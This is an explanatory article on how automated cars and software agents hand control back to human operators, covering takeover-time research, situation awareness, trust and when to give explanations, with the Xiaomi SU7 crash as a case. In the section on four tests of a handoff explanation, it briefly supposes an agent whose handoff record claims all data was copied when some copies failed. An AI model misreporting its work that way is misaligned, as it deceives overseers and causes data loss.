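# Explaining the handoff of control from an autonomous system to a human operator

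## What happens when control passes to a person

A handoff is the transfer of control over a running task from an autonomous system to a person. A car that drives itself on the motorway hands off when it reaches a stretch of road it cannot manage, and an autopilot hands off when it disconnects in flight. A software agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps, and it hands off when it stops partway through. The person who receives control is the operator, who may be a driver, a pilot, a drone controller or the user of an agent.

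Writers on driving also use the terms "handover", "takeover" and "transition of control", often to mean the same thing. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) makes a useful distinction between the first two. Handover is a process with stages, perhaps an alert and then a delay before the manual controls come back, and takeover is the moment when the driver has control and the automation is off.

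Just before a handoff, most operators are doing something else or watching without acting. They need to know why the system is handing over the task, what state the task is in and what they have to do, and the system is often the only source they can consult in time. Its explanation may be a chime with three words on a dashboard or several pages of text. The operator has to act on it, often with little chance to check it first.

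### Two handoffs and how they differ

A car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver plays a game on the central screen. Ahead, a construction zone closes the right lane and diverts traffic along temporary markings that the car cannot follow reliably. The car issues a takeover request, a signal that the operator must take control now. The driver has to stop playing, look up, work out where the lane goes and steer.

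For example, an agent might be asked to copy a company's customer records into a new database and then switch the company's applications over to it. The agent copies the records but stops before the switch, which requires approval that the database's owner hasn't given. The engineer who started the job that morning comes back to a half-finished migration and a written account of it, called the handoff record.

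The most obvious difference is how much time the person has. The car's time budget, the interval between the takeover request and the moment the car stops controlling or reaches the hazard, is a matter of seconds because the car keeps moving towards the cones. The old database goes on serving customers, so the engineer can read for minutes or hours before acting, although customers keep changing their details in the old database and the copy goes out of date. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar distinction. An industrial plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, but someone or something has to keep an aircraft stable in flight.

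Handoffs can also be planned or unplanned. A handoff is planned if the car's map shows the roadworks from miles away, and unplanned if the cameras pick up the first cones at close range. Morgan and colleagues expect unplanned handoffs to happen in an atmosphere of crisis. The benefit of planning may be limited, though. Morgan and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 46 drivers took back control either at regular intervals or at irregular moments that depended on how long they had looked away from the road. The drivers on the regular schedule watched the road ahead more, and more steadily, but both groups took equally long to steady the car in its lane.

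Finally, either the system or the person can start a handoff. A driver may take the wheel because the car is following a lorry too closely, and an engineer may interrupt an agent that seems to be going wrong. People who start a handoff have chosen the moment and know at least one reason for it. There is some evidence that this matters from transfers in the opposite direction, from person to automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators handled several simulated tasks at once, with an automated controller available to take over some of the work. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand work over, and in others the system forced the change. They kept a much better understanding of the situation when the change was voluntary. This is indirect evidence about taking control back, but it suggests that an unchosen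 change of control by itself somewhat reduces a person's understanding.

### Why Level 3 depends on a handoff

The standards body SAE International maintains a scale that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without help under the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere. Older texts draw the boundary differently. Morgan and colleagues, for example, grouped Levels 3 and 4 together as needing a driver who can step in.

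Level 3 is therefore the only level that lets the driver stop paying attention and then relies on the driver to start again. A Level 3 car may have a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, to use if the driver doesn't respond, but a car stopped in a live lane beside a construction zone is also a hazard.

A car's ability to converse does not change this arrangement. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a vehicle's flexible reasoning does not settle who performs the driving task or who serves as the fallback. A car that discusses its route fluently may still need its driver to take over at the roadworks. Much like the Level 3 driver, the engineer using the migration agent is free to do other work until the agent stops.

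### What automation takes away from the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, and her argument still shapes discussion of handoffs. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. When one of those tasks comes up, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has removed the practice that would have maintained that skill.

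Bainbridge described how operators lose manual skills they rarely use. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots, so the output swings around the target, and the operator cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often and learn it properly only by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody would be able to replace. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

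Besides skill, a person in control needs a running mental picture of the process, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act immediately has minimal information to act on. A handoff explanation is meant to supply some of that picture quickly, but it can do little to make up for a lack of practice.

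Telling the operator to keep watching does not solve the problem. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet.

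The evidence is mixed on whether the argument about skill carries over to software and AI assistance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both trials, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than people who had it produce the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but someone who gives a whole job to an agent is plainly having it produce the work.

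The evidence on the running picture points more clearly toward Bainbridge's view. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48% of the students who had worked with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it. On a later quiz, 41% of the AI group could recall no line at all, compared with 4% of the others. Respondents to the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) reported that they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do when they program with AI. They also reported stepping through code with a debugger less often, but finding and fixing bugs about as often. Neither study looked at handoffs from an agent, but both describe people who would have to start one by reading their own project as if it were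 new.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined the running picture more exactly as situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The driver who looks up from the game may perceive the cones at once, but takes longer to understand that they close the right lane, and longer still to anticipate that the van alongside will fill the gap on the left. Operators who have lost track of a task because they were not controlling or closely following it are said to be out of the loop.

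In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice, and then let the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people who review a machine's decisions take in less than people who make the decisions themselves.

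Kaber and Endsley then varied how much of the work the person kept. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They received a reward for each box they eliminated and a penalty for each they missed. They never had time to clear every box, so they needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between student and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation dropped out three times at random, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was going on.

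Students recovered control better when they had been carrying out actions themselves, one box at a time. They did worse at the levels of automation where they queued up boxes in advance for the computer, which Kaber and Endsley attribute to their thinking about future boxes and ignoring the present state of the screen. Only the second level of awareness, understanding, differed between conditions. Surprisingly, it was better at several high levels of automation than under manual control, apparently because the students had less to do. When the computer chose the strategy and the student helped generate the options, understanding was good but recovery was poor.

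That last result comes from a small experiment with a simple game, but it is important for anyone who writes handoff explanations. Operators can understand a situation and still be slow to take control of it. Driving shows something similar. Morgan and colleagues describe a simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers started braking as soon as a warning sounded, yet braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. (The simulated car dealt with some of the hazards itself, so the drivers may have expected it to deal with the rest.)

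Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. In a related pattern, called the lumberjack effect, more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. Researchers dispute whether this pattern holds in complex real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the claim. How much worse automation makes failures for experts is therefore less certain than the laboratory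 work suggests.

Operators are also poor judges of how aware they are. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's ratings of their situation awareness and objective measures of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

### Trust and trustworthiness

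Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is how well the system does what people rely on it to do. Either can change without the other. Feng separates reported trust from the intention to delegate, actual use and an understanding of the system's limits, and treats readiness to take over as distinct from all of these. A driver who happily leaves the driving to the car may be unable to resume it, and one who distrusts the car may be able to take over at any moment.

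Designers should want calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. A driver who plays a game on a clear motorway in a competent Level 3 car relies on it appropriately. If the driver is still playing when the first roadworks cones appear, that is too much reliance, even though the car is as capable as it was a minute earlier. People can also rely on a system too little, as when the engineer distrusts a sound copy of the database and spends the afternoon making another.

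An explanation can correct either mistake by making clear whether the situation has changed, but it can also create one. Feng warns that plausible wording can alter people's confidence in a vehicle without any change in what the vehicle can do. Endsley argues that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder people find it to judge how far to trust it. She was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and that judgment has presumably become harder as their prose has improved.

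### Four tests of a handoff explanation

A handoff explanation deserves the operator's trust if it is true and relevant to what the operator must do, and if it comes in time and the operator understands it.

Truth matters most in a handoff explanation because a false explanation can still do well on every other criterion. If the dashboard shows "sensor fault" when the real reason is a closed lane, the driver may react quickly but look for the wrong thing. If the handoff record lists every customer's data as copied when some of the copies failed, even a careful engineer who follows it will lose data. An agent's report can contradict the agent's logs, so a clear and confident record may still be wrong.

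Many true statements are useless at a handoff. The driver needs to know "right lane closed, move left", and an accurate figure for the car's confidence in the lane markings doesn't help. In the migration, the engineer needs to know that nobody has approved the switch and that they must not run it until someone does. That matters more than a list of forty completed steps. An unmet requirement of this kind is a binding condition. If the engineer reads only that the copy is complete and the switch comes next, they will reasonably run the switch.

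When the person needs the information depends on the action they have to take. The message about the lane is useless once the car has reached the cones. The engineer has hours, but still has to learn about the missing approval before the switch, so a log entry that the engineer reads afterwards is too late.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to observe. Feng describes a driver who is watching a film when the car prompts them to look at unfamiliar roadworks. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The glance may reflect understanding or mere compliance, and the answer may express confidence in the car, a wish to cooperate or actual readiness. An engineer's click on "acknowledge" is no easier to interpret. The car could ask a follow-up question, such as which lane is open, and the answer would be more informative, but the question would take time and attention that the driver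 needs for the manoeuvre.

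## How much time the operator needs

A car's handoff can include an explanation or a follow-up question only if the driver has seconds to spare. Researchers have repeatedly measured how long drivers need to take control. Their results range from under a second to about 40 seconds, partly because they stop timing at different points.

### From the request to stable control

The driver at the roadworks is playing a game when the car issues its takeover request, which starts the time budget. The driver looks up, begins to work out what is happening on the road ahead, and moves their hands back to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver then makes the first deliberate input, turning the wheel or pressing the brake to change the car's path or speed. After that, the driver still has to settle the car in its lane and go back to looking around as people normally do when they drive. These steps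 overlap, and their order can vary. Some drivers, for example, grab the wheel before they understand the scene.

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers differ on when manual driving starts. Some measure to motor readiness, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses the button that ends automated driving. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually defined as the steering wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) chose the deliberate input in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles. They cite studies in which the time to motor readiness barely changed between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Measuring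 only to motor readiness therefore misses most of what makes a takeover hard.

Both definitions leave out stable control, which takes the longest. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 people in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa and had them answer trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. After most requests to take over, they took 4.13 s on average to press the transfer button or the brake. Their gaze often took more than 20 s to return to a normal pattern, and their steering was more erratic in the first 30 s than afterwards. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that for 15 to 25 s a driver may have control of the car but still be liable to miss a hazard.

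They averaged gaze over a running window of 17 s, so some of that delay comes from the method. But they cite an earlier experiment by Merat and colleagues that also found a long delay. Drivers needed about 15 s to regain control and up to 40 s to stabilise the car completely. A driver who takes over in three seconds has only begun to steer or brake by then.

### How long drivers take

The review by Liang and colleagues takes its main figures from a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues. The average takeover time across studies was 2.72 s, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. Takeovers were faster in the road data that Favarò and colleagues collected, which covered 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The average for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 s, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 s. They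 see this gap as a reason for caution in applying simulator results to real cars. The manufacturers' drivers may also have been watching the road more closely than a volunteer playing a game would, in which case 1.14 s is a poor guide to how a Level 3 customer would respond.

Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent. In one set of urgent scenarios in the review, people who were watching a video or talking on the phone took an average of 1.88 to 2.56 s to respond, depending on the task and the type of alert. In a different laboratory, young drivers who were reading when a non-urgent request arrived took an average of 3.61 s, and older drivers took 4.33 s. The tasks and simulators also differed, so urgency may explain only part of the gap.

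Secondary tasks tend to lengthen takeover time, especially if they are mentally demanding, but traffic can matter more. Körber and colleagues found that a phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 s to young drivers' takeover times, while a change from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 s. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) combined two hazards, a pedestrian and a crash ahead, with three levels of distraction. The hazard had the largest effect on how people took over, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how people handled the car.

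A short takeover time is not necessarily a good sign either, because drivers react faster when they have less time. Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 s before an obstacle. On average, drivers took over after 2.10 s when they had 5 s and after 2.89 s when they had 7 s. Those with 5 s braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, while those with 7 s spent some of the extra time deciding what to do.

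### Why the average is a poor budget

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer than the average. Suppose, for example, that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 2.4 s and the standard deviation of the logarithm, sigma, is 0.5, the mean is 2.4 × e^(0.5²/2) = 2.72 s, the same as the average in the review.

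This distribution is illustrative, not fitted to the data, but its spread is plausible. Its standard deviation is about 53% of the mean, and in the experiments tabulated in the review, that ratio ranges from roughly 25% to 60%.

The time by which a given share of drivers has responded is 2.4 × e^(0.5z), where z is the z-score below which that share of a normal distribution falls. For 95% of drivers z is 1.645, and for 99% it is 2.326.

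| Time budget | Drivers who have made no deliberate input when it runs out |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the mean) | about 40% |
| 5.5 s | 5% |
| 7 s | 1.6% |
| 7.7 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.2% |

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would therefore leave two drivers in five late. Even with a budget that covers 99% of takeovers, about 1,000 drivers in 100,000 handoffs would not have begun to steer or brake when the car stopped driving. Across all situations, long takeovers are probably more common than this distribution implies. One study found an average takeover time of 19.79 s, but under this distribution fewer than one takeover in 50,000 would last that long.

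### Adding a buffer

Experimenters often use a fixed time budget of 7 s, and the experiments in the review recommend anything from 5 to 15 s. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 s, which is also the minimum that Chinese government guidelines suggest. Liang and colleagues argue that no single number can suit every driver and road. One study they cite found 7 s too long at 80 km/h and suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. They propose a budget that the car works out afresh for each handoff:

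Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time that remains after the driver's first deliberate input. The driver needs it to finish the manoeuvre, and it also allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets recommended in earlier experiments and found an average buffer of 6.00 s, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 s.

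The same researchers followed up an early version of the review, released in 2025, with a simulator experiment on the buffer, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). They had 57 people do a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. Three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" then signalled them to take control, 7 s before the car would reach a collision in its lane. Each person went through nine combinations of traffic density and memory load, and nobody crashed. Takeovers that left a buffer of 5 to 6 s went best, with drivers more satisfied, feeling less at risk and braking more gently. A buffer of 6 s was hardly better than one of 5 s.

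After each takeover, the experimenters also asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 s. Their answers led to a simple rule, which adds 6.35 s to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 s or less, and 5.30 s if it is longer. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 s would get 8.35 s, and one with a predicted time of 4 s would get 9.30 s.

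The evidence for these numbers is too weak to justify two decimal places. Every driver had the same 7 s, so only those who responded within about 2 s had a buffer of 5 or 6 s. These drivers may have driven better because they were more alert or had an easier scenario. The rule can also give a slower driver less time, since a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 s gets 9.35 s and one with 3.1 s gets 8.40 s.

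Liang and colleagues report that the rule matched drivers' preferred budgets with an average error 13% smaller than that of a flat 7 s. However, they tested the rule on the same preferences they had used to derive it, and a longer fixed budget might have done nearly as well. No participant experienced a budget that adapted to them. The rule is also meant for situations that are not time-critical, because a car cannot add a buffer when a van suddenly cuts in.

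Liang and colleagues argue in their review that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak and then decline. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. The Iowa experiment included a motorway exit with three increasingly urgent warnings over 30 s. The largest group of drivers took control after about 22 s, roughly two seconds after the last warning began. They may have spent the first 20 s studying the road, or they may have spent them on trivia.

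The left side of this curve has much better support than the right. Liang and colleagues drew the curve as a qualitative hypothesis and set out the experiments needed to measure it. They expect safety to stay high past the peak while comfort and efficiency decline. Some evidence suggests the opposite, since older people in one study preferred 45 s to 15 s. Very long budgets probably bring little extra benefit and some inattention, but nobody has established where the harm begins.

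### Predicting how long a particular driver will take

A car that cannot predict how quickly its driver will respond has to allow enough time for slow drivers. In the lognormal example, the car needs to allow 10.8 s to cover 95% of drivers, including a 5.3 s buffer. If it could predict response times well, it could ask a drowsy driver to take over earlier and an alert one later.

Driver monitoring would help predict how long the driver needs to take over. A cabin camera tracks the driver's gaze and head position, and sensors in the wheel and pedals detect whether the driver's hands and feet are on them. Radar and satellite positioning provide data on the traffic and the road, and a wearable device may add heart rate. A model trained on earlier takeovers uses these signals to estimate the takeover time. The car has to calculate this estimate before it issues the takeover request.

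The review by Liang and colleagues rates the evidence for road context and for hand and foot position as strong, and the evidence for heart rate and similar signals as emerging. Its text describes gaze as ready for deployment, but one of its tables lists gaze as emerging. If the hazard affects a takeover more than the driver's distraction does, as the results of Azimi and colleagues suggest, a system that monitors only the driver will miss much of what matters.

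Published accuracy figures for takeover prediction vary widely with the task. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites a neural network called DeepTake that classifies whether drivers intend to take over, how quickly they do it and how well, with accuracies of 83% to 96%. It also cites a study that tried to separate good from bad control using a window of only 3 s and reached an F1 score of 64%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Researchers train most such models in advance, and the models do not adjust during a takeover, so they may fail when the driver is unusual or the hazard is unfamiliar.

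Data from real roads are more discouraging. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 173 people driving their own cars with Level 2 assistance for 204.9 hours, with video of the road and cabin and data from the car. Models could recognise that a driver was taking back control when they had access to the driver's steering and pedal inputs. Without those inputs, and with each recording ending before the takeover began, every model did little better than a guess based on how often takeovers happen.

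These drivers intervened by choice, so the benchmark does not measure how long someone takes to respond to a request. Still, it suggests that cabin video and vehicle data are of little use for predicting what drivers will do until they start doing it. For now, a cautious designer might use monitoring to give more time to a driver who looks unready, such as one who has turned to face the back seat, but giving less time to a driver who merely looks ready is much harder to justify.

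### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, and the three students in it died. Xiaomi's motorway assistance feature, Navigate on Autopilot, had been driving at 116 km/h towards a stretch where roadworks diverted traffic into the opposite lane. This was a Level 2 system, as TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) points out, so the driver had to stay attentive throughout, and the car did not promise her any particular time budget. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces the timeline that the company published:

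- **22:28:17:** The car issued a mild distraction alert.
- **22:36:48:** It told the driver to hold the steering wheel.
- **22:44:24:** It warned "Obstacle ahead" and began to slow down.
- **22:44:25:** The driver took control, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%.
- **22:44:26:** The wheel was about 1 degree to the right and the brake at 38%.
- **22:44:26 to 22:44:28:** The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

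The timestamps indicate that the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the interval at two seconds and TechNode at no more than three. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, and AFP (2025) give the same sequence, except that AFP says the car handed control to the driver and Lew says the driver retook it. All these accounts rely on Xiaomi's preliminary data. The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the victims, told an interviewer that he was sceptical of the company's statement.

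This was a fast takeover by the usual measure. The driver acted about a second after the warning, and her steering and braking were far above the thresholds that researchers use for a deliberate input. But she had only one to three seconds to understand the diversion, slow down and steer around the barrier. Hard braking typically takes about 60% of pedal pressure, according to KrASIA, roughly twice what she first applied. An engineer told the outlet that such a sharp turn at that speed could easily cause a skid. The car nearly cleared the barrier but struck it with its front right side.

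The warning was accurate, but it did not tell the driver that her lane was closed or which way to go. A fuller spoken warning would have taken most of her remaining time. She needed an earlier warning, which the car's sensors probably could not have provided. The car had no lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and helps to detect stationary objects early. An industry insider told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this kind can detect objects up to about 100 m away but become much less reliable beyond 60 m. The car was travelling at 32 m per second, so even detection at 100 m would have given the driver only about three seconds. A time budget of 7 s would have required detection at 226 m. The car's automatic emergency braking was not designed to respond to barriers or traffic cones.

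To give the driver more time, the car would have needed to know about the roadworks in advance or approach them more slowly. Predicting her takeover time better would not have given her more time. At 60 km/h, the same 100 m would have given her six seconds.

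## When to explain: before, with or after the request

In the Xiaomi crash, the words "Obstacle ahead" had to serve as both warning and explanation, and there was no time for more. If a car detects the need for a handoff earlier, its designer can have it give the reason before the takeover request, together with the request, after the driver has taken over, or only when the driver asks.

A driver who hears about the roadworks in advance has time to listen and look before doing anything. An explanation that comes with the request can use the car's latest information, and the driver has an obvious reason to pay attention. Afterwards, the driver is less busy and can take in a longer explanation, but it comes too late to help with that handoff. An explanation given only on demand takes no time or attention from a driver who already understands.

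### Four ways to announce a handoff

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these options in a driving simulator. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played the number puzzle 2048 on a tablet while the car drove itself through a city towards a construction zone. Another vehicle made the approach harder, for example by weaving between lanes or carrying an unsecured load. The takeover request was a beep 15 s before the construction zone, and drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel to confirm that they had taken over.

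Some drives also included advance notice that a request was coming. Each participant drove once in each of four conditions, rated the workload after every drive and ranked the conditions at the end.

| Condition | 30 s before the zone | 15 s before the zone | Mean rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | nothing | beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation with the request | nothing | beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
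| Advance notice | notice | beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation | notice and explanation | beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

The drivers cared more about when they were notified than about whether they were given a reason. Thirteen ranked advance notice with an explanation first, and nobody ranked the beep alone first. But advance notice with an explanation and advance notice without one differed by only 0.17 of a rank, which could easily be chance. Both ranked about a whole place better than an explanation that came with the request.

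The interviews help explain the ranking. One participant said they knew from the beep that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Nine found the beep alone too fast, too sudden or too pressuring. Eight thought the advance explanation took too long or contained too much information, and one preferred the plain notice because it left room to form their own idea of the situation.

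Wiehr and colleagues report that drivers felt the most time pressure with the beep alone. Average time pressure was far lower with plain advance notice than in any other condition, and adding an explanation to the notice seems to have removed most of that benefit.

The study measured preference, workload and trust, and has no results on how quickly or how well people took over. Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions, and neither did any part of the workload except time pressure. The researchers had planned for 48 participants, but the pandemic closed the university. Wiehr and colleagues cite earlier experiments that provide some evidence on performance. In one, a sound well before the handoff led people to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner. In another, people who received an early explanation of the manoeuvre they would need responded faster and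 stayed further from a collision.

### How long an explanation takes to say

One possible reason for the ranking is the length of the explanation. In the sample message that Wiehr and colleagues print, the car warns of an erratic red car that has changed lanes three times in 10 seconds. It adds that the driver may be ill or drunk, and finishes by telling the participant to take over before the construction zone. The English version has 35 words. At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking pace, it takes

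35 ÷ 150 × 60 = 14 s.

If the message starts at the same time as the request, 15 s before the construction zone, it ends 1 s before the car reaches the zone. The instruction to take over follows 24 other words, so it begins 9.6 s into the message, 5.4 s before the zone. Drivers knew what the beep meant, so they did not have to wait for the instruction, but they had to listen while they looked up, assessed the traffic and steered. If the same message starts 30 s before the zone, it ends 16 s before the zone, just before the beep.

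This calculation is not a finding of the study, because Wiehr and colleagues did not vary the length of the message. Their participants also heard it in German, which may take more or less time. The advance explanation may have been longer than 35 words. If the car spoke its 15-word notice first, the two together would take 20 s and run past the beep, consistent with the complaints that it took too long.

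At the same pace, five words take 2 s, and a car at 100 km/h travels 56 m in that time. When time is short, the car can therefore name a cause but can hardly explain it in detail. In a simulator study by Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, the car said the Japanese for "Thick fog, take over!" twice in 4 s. A light can be quicker than speech. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Borojeni and colleagues in which a strip of LEDs signalled the request and indicated features of the road such as roadblocks. The strip prompted drivers to check their surroundings, and they reacted faster.

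A long explanation has to start early, so the car must know about the hazard early too. At 100 km/h, a car travels 833 m in 30 s, well beyond the range of the cameras in the Xiaomi crash. A map can show roadworks that far ahead, and Wiehr and colleagues suggest that other cars could report an erratic driver. They concede that no car can realistically foresee 30 s ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. In such cases the car can explain only with the request or afterwards.

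### Before or after the car acts

*Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018), a University of Michigan study, compared explanations before and after an event more directly, though not in handoffs. The simulated car kept driving throughout, and the explanations covered its own surprising actions, such as an unexpected change of route. Eight people each experienced four versions: the car explained 7 s before it acted, explained within 1 s afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained 7 s before and asked for approval.

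When participants ranked the versions by how much they trusted the car, the early explanation had the best average rank, 1.7. Asking for approval came next at 2.3, followed by explaining afterwards at 2.7 and no explanation at 3.3. On the trust questionnaire, the early explanation scored 5.9 and the other versions scored 5.6. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Haspiel and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from them. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) nevertheless cite the study as concluding that drivers favour explanations just before an action.

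The larger experiment that followed does support that claim. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 people with the same four versions. Participants reported higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it when it explained an action beforehand. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Lionel Robert, who worked on both studies, told the University of Michigan that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much." He thinks people base trust on expectations, which an explanation can shape only if it comes first.

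This is indirect evidence about handoffs. Du and colleagues studied a car that never needs its driver to take over, and their participants at most had to approve or reject an action it proposed. A driver at the roadworks has to steer, and an explanation that makes them comfortable with the car's decisions may not help them do that.

### Explaining after the takeover

Körber and colleagues (2018) tested explanations given after a takeover request. Forty people each experienced three takeovers, and half of them heard the reason 14 s after each request. These people felt that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better than the others did, but they did not trust or accept the system more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, which is appropriate if the car really cannot handle roadworks.

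Matsuo and colleagues point out that this experiment did not check whether people's understanding was correct. The explanation at 14 s may also have come while people were still busy, since drivers in the Iowa simulator study were still liable to miss hazards 15 to 25 s after taking control.

Matsuo and colleagues therefore split the explanation in two. Their car gave the cause in a few words with the request, and gave the full reason only after the driver had switched the automation back on. This second explanation was a 10 s message that named the exact limit, such as fog that limited the car's view to 40 m ahead. Drivers switched the automation back on about 35 s after the takeover on average, and the message began 5 s later.

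The experiment had 45 participants in three groups of 15. One group heard only "Take over!", another also heard the cause, and the third heard the cause and later the reason. Each participant completed 13 drives, eight of which included a takeover request. The car could not handle thick fog or curves with a radius below 230 m. In many drives, fog and a curve appeared together but at most one of them was beyond the car's limits, so the driver could easily blame the wrong one.

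On the 14th drive, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather without issuing a takeover request. The automation switched off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 s later.

| What drivers had heard on earlier drives | Collisions when the request failed | Median score on a test of the car's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 7 of 15 | 9 of 13 |
| Request with cause | 6 of 15 | 12 of 13 |
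| Request with cause, reason afterwards | 1 of 15 | 13 of 13 |

Of the 15 drivers who had heard the reasons, 12 took control before the automation switched off, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. An explanation that comes too late for one handoff can evidently prepare the driver for a later one, even if the car fails to announce it. The full reason also did not raise drivers' reported workload.

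The conditions were favourable, though. Participants met the same two limits repeatedly within two hours, with no game or film to distract them, and the final curve was as sharp as one they had already driven in clear weather. A customer might meet a particular limit only a few times a year and forget the reason in between. Even so, dividing the explanation this way makes sense because it leaves the longer part for when the driver can listen.

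### Letting the driver ask

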